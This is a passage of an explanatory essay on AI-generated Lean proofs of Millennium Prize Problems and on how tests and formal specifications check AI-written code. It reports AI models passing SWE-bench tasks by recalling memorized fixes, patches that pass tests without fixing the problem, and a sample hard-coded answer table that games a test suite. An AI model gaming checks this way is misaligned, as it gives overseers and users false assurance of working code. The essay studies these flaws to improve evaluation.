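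People can also check a new definition by asking for proofs of facts that should hold under any correct definition, such as agreement with an older definition in familiar cases. Joseph Myers, another participant in the discussion that Rute started, notes that some definitions need such supporting theorems before anyone can be confident in them. The kernel can check those proofs too, so part of the audit becomes mechanical. A test that 4^(3/2) equals 8 would have exposed the error in Tao's inequality, because the Lean version gave 4.

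Such tests work only if people know the right answers. When an AI introduces a concept that mathematicians have never used, there may be no older definition to compare it with and no list of facts it should satisfy. People would then have to decide whether the concept is worth having, which is much more like refereeing a paper than checking a translation.

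## What happened when AI proofs met problem statements written in 2000

Old, famous questions mostly avoid this difficulty because people agreed on their concepts long before anyone used AI to work on them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, named seven of them Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Experts wrote an official description of each problem, so the institute had settled what would count as a solution before it knew whether a person or an AI would produce one.

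Between September and November 2026, AI systems answered all or part of three Millennium Prize Problems: the Navier–Stokes equations, Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis. Each proof came with a Lean version, and people accepted the results mainly because of it, before they had digested the arguments. Since the proofs are correct, these cases test the problem statements rather than the provers.

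### A statement that was already in the library

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. Complex numbers have a real part and an imaginary part, so they can be pictured as points on a plane. The function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the positions of these other zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate. Computers had already confirmed that trillions of them have real part 1/2, but no number of examples could prove the conjecture.

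On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Reading the Lean at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

Nobody had to write a formal statement to compare it with, because one had been in Mathlib for some time. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that put it there. In words, the Mathlib version says that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, provided that:

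- s is not equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n;
- s is not 1.

A reader can audit this in a few minutes. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the first condition removes −2, −4, −6 and so on, as it should. The second excludes 1 because Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value there, as it does for division by 0. An unnecessary exclusion could weaken the theorem, but this one doesn't, because the assigned value isn't 0. The fraction 1/2 is a division of real numbers, so Lean doesn't round it down as it did with Tao's exponent.

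That leaves the definition of the zeta function, which is much harder to read, but the library offers some indirect evidence that it is correct. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes if its first term and its step share no factor. That proof uses close relatives of the zeta function, so serious mistakes in the shared definitions would probably have hindered it. The statement also predates Alpöge and Claude's proof, so they couldn't have shaped it to suit their argument, and it served as the independent reference that the MIP* = RE team had lacked.

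The comparison was therefore quick. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement. On 21 November, one day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

Checking the proof took a lot of computing but little thought. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, cites a log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT published. All 175,187 modules of the library compiled, and several checkers developed separately from Lean's kernel accepted the full proof. A rerun through the standard kernel was unfinished on 22 November.

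People still had to do some reading, mostly to find out how much Alpöge had proved. The library's five main theorems go beyond the original hypothesis to the functions in Dirichlet's theorem. Many mathematicians call this the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but some use that name for a statement about much wider families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover, so anyone who plans to build on the result has to read the theorem itself.

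### Four ways to solve Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The main one is Newton's second law applied to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of friction, pressure and f, an outside force such as stirring. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means the fluid cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume.

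The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. The alternative is *breakdown*, in which the speed somewhere grows without bound in a finite time. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official description, listed four results that would win the prize:

| Alternative | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
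| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth start stays smooth for ever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth start stays smooth for ever |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Allowed | Some smooth start and force lead to breakdown |
| D | A pattern that repeats in all directions | Allowed | Some smooth start and force lead to breakdown |

The force itself must be smooth, and in C it must also fade at large distances, as Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains.

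A and C could both be true, because a fluid left alone might stay smooth forever while a carefully chosen force makes it break down. Zero counts as a smooth force, so refuting A would also prove C. C is an easier target because it can be proved without refuting A.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running on an internal model found it in 88 hours, and a second model took another 17 hours to write it in Lean. The company had given A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the search covered every accepted answer, and such a search tends to end with whichever one is feasible to prove.

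Allowing a force f doesn't make the problem trivial. Anyone can write down a motion whose speed goes to infinity and rearrange the equation to find f, but f would normally go to infinity too, which Fefferman's conditions rule out. In OpenAI's construction, a vortex spirals inward and stretches thin, and the other terms of the equation grow without bound while almost cancelling, much as terms of 1,000,003 and −1,000,000 would leave a force of only 3. The fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays finite throughout.

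### The question mathematicians had in mind

Most specialists had been working on a fluid with no outside force. They wanted to know whether the fluid's own motion can cause breakdown, and a breakdown produced by a precisely contrived force doesn't answer that. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the Clay problem settled but says that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not". On 17 September three mathematicians strengthened the objection by proving that OpenAI's breakdown disappears if the force is removed, so no refinement of the method could answer the unforced question.

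Howlett gives the model too much credit by describing the result as a loophole that it found and exploited. Fefferman had offered C openly since 2000, and Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the approach that uses outside forces. Córdoba also defends the question itself, arguing that every fluid we know of is under some kind of force.

Fefferman didn't object either. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, he says he is "thrilled that the problem was solved" and calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The Clay Institute said on 10 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

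So Fefferman, the institute and the critics all agreed that C was an accepted answer. As with the first attack on KataGo, they disagreed about how much it mattered to win under the written rules. In his description of the problem, Fefferman listed four results as equally good, while most specialists cared far more about some than others. Anyone could have noticed this difference in the 26 years the text was public, but there was little reason to worry about it until somebody proved C without settling A.

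The unforced question now has an answer as well. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and that the proof comes with a Lean formalization. The proof follows a strategy that specialists expected. It starts with a numerical approximation to a flow that keeps repeating its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution exists nearby.

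Hindustan Times reported that the release left out a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, although the research paper says the file will follow. Without it, outsiders can follow the strategy but can't repeat the whole check. Even when a proof uses Lean, everything needed to check it still has to be published.

If this proof had come first, the gap in the official description might never have attracted attention. A proof of breakdown in infinite space without an external force, from a starting state that meets Fefferman's conditions, also proves C, so one result would have satisfied both the institute and the specialists. The mismatch mattered for ten weeks because the easier alternative was proved first.

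### Five derivatives where the paper uses four

OpenAI released two versions of its argument, a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for the kernel to check. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) identifies places where the two proofs differ.

One of their small examples shows how this can happen. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. ChatGPT found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem was true, but the original argument for it was still wrong.

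Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is a step that undoes a derivative. The step starts from a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined. It then finds a function G whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F, and limits how sharply G can vary. For any whole number m from 0 upwards, the two versions say:

- In the paper, the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 limit the derivatives of G up to order m.
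- In Lean, the limit depends on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The paper's claim is stronger because it assumes less about F. A function with a very fine ripple can have a modest fourth derivative and an enormous fifth one. The paper's bound would then still be useful, while the Lean bound would allow G to be huge.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both split F into waves of different frequencies and undo the derivative by dividing each wave by a number that may be small, which loses one power of the frequency k. Four extra derivatives then leave terms that shrink like 1/k³, and five leave terms that shrink like 1/k⁴. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the exponent is greater than 2, so both arguments work, and the Lean proof uses more smoothness than it needs.

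The paper's bound therefore looks right, and Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute it. They say that Lean hasn't verified OpenAI's written proof, but make no claim about whether the proof is correct. In a second example, the paper bounds the effect of pressure using one quantity, while the Lean version also needs another and reaches its bound by a different argument. Neither bound is easily derived from the other.

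None of this affects the theorem. The kernel checked the whole Lean argument, including the version with five derivatives. F is smooth, which means it has derivatives of every order, so it meets the requirement for one more. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code establishes the result.

It does affect people who rely on the paper for anything besides its main theorem. A mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound can't cite Lean for it and has to check the argument by hand. A referee can't approve the paper's explanation just because Lean certified its conclusion. OpenAI describes the Lean files as formalizations of the "results" in its papers, which is accurate for the main theorem, but readers could easily take it to cover every lemma.

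Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is harder, in general, than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Their claim covers all possible texts, including badly ambiguous ones. People can still compare one lemma with one Lean theorem, just as programmers can see that a particular program stops despite the halting problem. But the claim is a reason to doubt that one automatic tool could certify every explanation.

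### What it takes for a theory to exist

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions agree very closely with experiments, but physicists get them by approximation. The official problem, written by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, is to prove that the quantum theory exists as an exact mathematical object in four dimensions and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

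On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part, and five outside physicists it had convened spent two weeks assessing it. The Indian newspaper Mint reports that they checked whether the Lean theorem matched the official problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The Lean proof has about a million lines. A separate explanation in English has 1,147 pages, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand". They initially published only the Lean code, and released the explanation after criticism of the secrecy.

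It is normal to certify a statement without understanding its proof, but here the statement itself is the difficulty. Whether a zero has real part 1/2 is a yes-or-no question, but whether a quantum theory exists depends on what properties an object must have to count as one. Jaffe and Witten refer to published lists of axioms as a minimum. One list, the Wightman axioms, requires among other things that the theory agree with special relativity, that energy never be negative, and that measurements not affect each other if they are too far apart for light to pass between them.

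MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, summarises the committee's assessment. The committee reported that OpenAI's construction satisfies the Wightman axioms, and it left the mass gap open.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects that this still isn't what the problem requires. He points to a clause in which Jaffe and Witten exclude *weak existence*, a kind of proof that establishes that some limiting object exists but little else about it. Physicists usually approximate space and time by a grid of points and then make the grid finer. A weak-existence proof shows that the results stay bounded, so they must converge along at least some sequence of ever finer grids.

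Such a sequence may not be the only one. The numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … stay within bounds, and from any such list we can pick out infinitely many terms that approach a limit. But one choice approaches 1 and another approaches −1, and the argument that a limit exists doesn't determine which to choose. For a physical theory, a limit could also describe particles that never interact.

Jaffe and Witten exclude weak existence unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind they exclude, and that it establishes neither the mass gap nor anything comparable.

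The committee's finding on the Wightman axioms answers much of the question, since the axioms are one of the two examples. Woit's objection is strongest if a proof must establish both. But then nobody could solve the first part without also solving the second, and Jaffe and Witten would have little reason to set a separate condition for "the existence part". Reading the two as examples fits the text better.

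That doesn't settle the matter, because even a theory of particles that never interact can satisfy the axioms. Someone still has to judge whether the object OpenAI constructed is really Yang–Mills theory. Taken literally, the clause also concerns the techniques a proof uses. A kernel can confirm that the limit has a certain property, but judging whether "other techniques" established it requires understanding the argument, and the committee didn't claim to understand all of it.

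Witten, who helped write the clause, calls the proof a "very important milestone" but expects it to change little about how physicists work. A proof of the mass gap would matter more to them, because it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons. Witten guesses that such a proof is "pretty far off". OpenAI's model could build on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, but Witten knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap.

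### Correct, but not yet understood

A Lean proof isn't enough to win the prize. Before the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a solution, a qualifying outlet must publish it, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Alpöge had not published a full written account of the Riemann proof by December 2026. If a journal published one in January 2027, the institute could not consider it before January 2029.

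When people wrote these rules, general acceptance of a long proof was evidence both that it was correct and that some mathematicians understood it, because they checked proofs by understanding them. Lean can check a proof without anyone understanding it, so specialists can now be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. The word "acceptance" doesn't settle whether that is enough. The mathematician James Maynard told reporters he was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

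Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". In an update on 4 December, the institute acknowledged that formal verification was much less developed when the rules were drafted, but said that their two principles, correctness and wide acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold. The institute expects that it will be laborious for people to fully understand the Riemann proof, and still sees value in an unhurried assessment. It was pleased with how understanding of the Navier–Stokes work was developing, and didn't discuss Yang–Mills.

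The Clay Mathematics Institute is entitled to settle the point this way because its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to modify or interpret the rules. Its one previous award also shows that the understanding needn't come from the solver. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never published it in a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing out the details, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

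### How much people still had to judge

The time each committee or community needed is a rough guide to how much they still had to judge. For the Riemann hypothesis it was a day, because Loeffler, Stoll and other Mathlib contributors had already done the hard part of turning the official question into definitions that a computer can compare. For Yang–Mills, five experts needed two weeks, and people still dispute the result. Jaffe and Witten's description was as old as the others, but that didn't make it precise, because they had written it for readers who would know a satisfactory theory when they saw one.

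It took little judgment to decide whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result met Fefferman's problem description, but a great deal to decide whether meeting it answered the right question. No tool for comparing formal statements could have helped, because the statements matched. In 2000, Fefferman could have prevented the argument by ranking the four alternatives or by offering the prize only for an unforced result. He would have had to guess which alternative a future solver would reach first and which ones mathematicians would care about by then.

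Tao ranks three results announced on 20 November by how well people have digested them so far. A proof of breakdown for fluids without friction comes first because its authors wrote it for people to read. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof is second, since its strategy is clear but its paper still needs work. The Riemann proof is last, although it needed the least fresh judgment to certify. Tao expects digesting it to take some time, though it helps that there is a human author to ask. Of the three, it may need the most judgment before the Clay Institute can award a prize for it.

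## Whether tests and software specifications stay adequate as AI-written code improves

Programmers rarely have anything like the official description of a Millennium Prize Problem. In most projects, the closest thing to a written definition of correct behaviour is a set of tests that contributors add to as they fix bugs. In 2023 researchers turned tests of this kind into SWE-bench, which became a standard benchmark for AI coding. Models failed most of its tasks when it appeared but now pass most of them, so it is a good case for studying how a fixed check holds up as the work it checks improves.

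### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. Somebody had reported a problem, known as an issue, and somebody else had fixed it in a *pull request*, a proposed change to the project's code that also contained new tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the benchmark reuses them:

1. An AI agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests.
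2. The agent changes the code. The change is its *patch*.
3. The benchmark runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, to see whether the patch solves the problem.
4. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the original fix, to see whether the patch broke anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. Nobody reads the patch, so the verdict depends entirely on tests that contributors wrote to check one particular fix.

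In one task, a user complains that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called `copy`. An agent could reasonably make the setting work. But the contributors had decided to phase it out and warn anyone who used it, so the test checks for the exact wording of that warning. They had settled the wording in a discussion the agent can't see.

### What people checked in 2024

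OpenAI and the benchmark's creators tried to remove such tasks by having 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers each gave a task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for whether the issue was too vague and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either rating or reported another major problem.

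The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. The screening removed 68.3% of tasks, and 500 of the remaining 540 or so became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

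Both questions were about good patches that the tests might reject. Developers could also report tests that were easy to game, but only in a free-form comment. This made sense at the time, because OpenAI was worried about underestimating what models could do. But it meant that "Verified" was a much stronger assurance against rejecting good patches than against accepting bad ones.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

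In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found.

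At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or 82, had serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One pull request had fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
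- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The audit covered tasks chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, still well above an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% by the research group Epoch AI. The true figure could be higher, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Their tests can be passed, since o3 regularly did so, but they may also accept wrong solutions.

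The flaws also mattered more as models improved. The table shows, for three model scores, the largest share of failures that the 82 flawed tasks could explain.

| Score | Tasks failed | Share the flaws could explain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 33.2% | 334 | 25% |
| 74.9% | about 126 | 65% |
| 80.9% | about 96 | 86% |

The tests did not change between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 most failures had to be the model's mistakes, but by 2026 flaws in the tests could account for most of the remaining failures.

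These are upper limits, because models sometimes pass flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the new line of code from the fix and its position in the file.

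If a test requires something that isn't in the issue, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a better programmer fails. A rising score may then reflect what was in the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The same faults in its successor

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, but they also come from the history of existing projects. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their reviews identified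 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

This time the reviewers also looked for tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. The 445 tasks that passed the filter got no closer review, so both totals may be too low.

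Models can pass some of the broken tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken and 65.9% are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Tests that accept incomplete work could explain 9.4 points of that. The other 5 points must come from tasks whose main flaw was being too strict, vague or misleading, which a model needs luck, a good guess or prior knowledge to pass. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied fixes from the projects' own change histories, which gave them that prior knowledge.

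OpenAI traces many of these faults to the source of the tasks. Contributors write issues and tests for each other, often over a long conversation, and they don't intend a test that suits one known fix to define every acceptable fix. The company now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It also notes that better models make faulty tests easier to find.

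### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A software project also requires more of a patch than passing the tests. The project's maintainers read a patch before deciding whether to merge it into the main code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

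The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their rejections of AI patches probably reflect the reviewer as much as the code. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. Strictness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap. When METR also counted patches that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests gave them. About 85% of the human patches met that standard.

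Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. Rejections for poor quality show a flaw in the tests only if passing is supposed to mean that a patch is ready to merge. But a patch that passes without fixing the problem is a wrong acceptance even if passing is only supposed to mean that the problem is fixed. As models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality.

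The comparison disadvantages the models because they had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise a patch after review. It also favors them, since METR told the maintainers not to require new tests. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. The original fixes were small, about 17 lines on average, and the newest model dates from 2025. The gap appeared to widen over time, but METR considers that evidence weak, and the trend mostly disappears when only the leading models are counted.

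METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrong rejection for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, because OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a good patch, not whether it had done so. An unfair test still gives the correct verdict when it rejects a bad patch. Wrong rejections become common only when models start to write good patches for the tasks with unfair tests, which fits the pattern in OpenAI's audit.

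### How to audit a test suite

Programmers have two standard ways to measure a test suite without asking a maintainer. *Coverage* is the share of the code that runs during the tests. *Mutation testing* plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many of them make a test fail. Suppose a library charges nothing for books up to 7 days late, and $10 after that:

```
def fine(days_late):
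    if days_late > 7:
        return 10
    return 0
```

The suite has two tests: a book 3 days late costs $0, and a book 20 days late costs $10. Between them they run every line, so coverage is 100%. Here is what happens with five planted faults:

| Planted fault | 3 days (should be 0) | 20 days (should be 10) | Caught? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| `> 7` becomes `< 7` | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| `return 10` becomes `return 11` | 0 | 11 | Yes |
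| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| `> 7` becomes `>= 7` | 0 | 10 | No |
| `> 7` becomes `> 8` | 0 | 10 | No |

The mutation score is 3 out of 5. Both surviving faults are at the boundary, and tests for 7 and 8 days would catch them. Coverage did not reveal this gap, and it would be 100% even if the tests ran the function without checking its results.

Mutation testing still needs some human judgment. For example, changing `> 7` to `>= 8` makes no difference when days are counted in whole numbers, so no test can catch the change, and somebody has to recognise that it isn't a fault.

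Neither measuring coverage nor planting faults can reveal a missing rule. If the library exempts children from fines, the function is wrong, but it has no line about children to cover or to plant a fault in.

The scores also belong to the code that the auditor measured, and an AI may submit something quite different:

```
def fine(days_late):
    return {3: 0, 7: 0, 8: 10, 20: 10}[days_late]
```

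This version looks up stored answers. It passes all four tests with 100% coverage, and its mutation score is also perfect because changing any number in it makes a test fail. But it crashes if a book is 9 days late.

Mutation testing could have exposed many of the tests in SWE-bench Pro that accept incorrect code. It would have done little about the main fault in SWE-bench Verified, which is that tests reject correct code, because it doesn't penalise tests for doing so.

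### Reviewing code with and without the rule

Someone who knows what a program is for can notice a missing rule. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much that knowledge helps an AI reviewer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the company gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of code containing 21 known logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. In some trials the model had to work out the rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it.

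| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing informally that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |

The model had to submit an input on which the faulty and repaired programs behaved differently, so a plausible complaint wasn't enough. Some models had memorized many of the older bugs in training, which may have inflated the totals. But both columns use the same model and bugs, so memorization is unlikely to explain the difference.

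Newer models need the rule less. Reviewing code without it, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the experiment used rules that people had already identified while fixing the bugs. For new code, somebody has to think of the rules first, which is also the hard part of writing a formal specification.

### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

A formal specification can rule out the table of stored answers, because it covers every input. What remains exposed is anything outside the specification, as researchers found well before AI wrote proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers cooperate to act as one. Each came with machine-checked proofs, and the researchers found 16 bugs:

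- Eleven were in the layer that connects verified code to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and could crash when it didn't.
- Three were in the verification tools. One made a tool report that any program had passed, including programs that were plainly false, if the underlying prover crashed.
- Two were in the specifications.

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the complex rules the computers use to agree with each other, although the researchers searched for more than eight months. Four comparable systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. Even so, the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered.

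One of the specification bugs involved repeated requests. If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and the server should recognise the repeat. Otherwise it might, for instance, add 1 to a counter twice. The IronFleet system handled repeats correctly, but its specification didn't require it to. The researchers disabled this handling by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't regard it as a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour didn't include handling repeats.

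The researchers then built a tool that finds such gaps by mutation testing, using the specification in place of the test suite. The tool disables random pieces of the program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If the proof succeeds, the program was doing something useful that the specification doesn't require. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the gap in one, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third. It can't find a requirement missing from both the program and the specification, like the exemption for children.

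The code around a verified program is still a weak point. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software every Lean program needs in order to run.

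### Proofs for 123 libraries

AI has made proofs like these far easier to produce. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), and the proof checker Rocq accepted them.

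The properties came from tests that already existed. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each had small test programs that feed generated data into it. As RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* explains, Claude turned these fuzz tests into formal specifications and then proved that 239 of them couldn't crash under stated conditions. Whoever wrote the fuzz tests had therefore already chosen which parts of each library to examine. Like Lean's kernel, Rocq can't check whether Claude's specifications faithfully translate the tests.

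A fuzz test tries some inputs, while the proof covers all inputs up to a size limit. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzing easily misses such cases. When Claude found bugs, it repaired them and proved the repaired code.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems require a program to exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RBC-Ukraine adds that they cover only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in a single file. The guarantee therefore excludes bugs that need a larger input or two tasks running at once.

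A specification that only requires a library not to crash leaves out nearly everything the library is for. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash, and it could satisfy the specification just as the empty list satisfied the faulty sorting specification. But "doesn't crash" is a very useful property because it means nearly the same thing for an image decoder as for a compression library, so people can define it once and apply it hundreds of times.

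Theorem's *lf-lean* extends this idea to what it calls task-level specification generators. People define what correctness means for a whole type of task, and software then produces the specification for each case. Theorem applied this to translation from Rocq to Lean and reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. The approach suits translation because the new version must preserve the meaning of the original, whereas a program that does something new has no original to match.

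### Who checks the specification now

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, approves of Anthropic and Theorem working on compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. With this approach, people don't have to trust the compiler, which produces those instructions, or model each programming language separately. They still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people state which properties of which program they have proved.

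Reviewing specifications becomes more urgent as proofs become easier to produce. When verification took experts years, readers could assume that nobody would spend the effort on a trivial property, and other researchers scrutinised and built on the few systems that existed. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000, and the number of reviewers hasn't grown with it. A bug report is easier to review than a proof's definitions, because anyone can run the failing input.

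Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal messaging app's protocol in half a day for under $500, where a similar job had taken three specialists five months. But it also quotes Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further faults in the verified code by testing it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the 2017 bugs support their claim.

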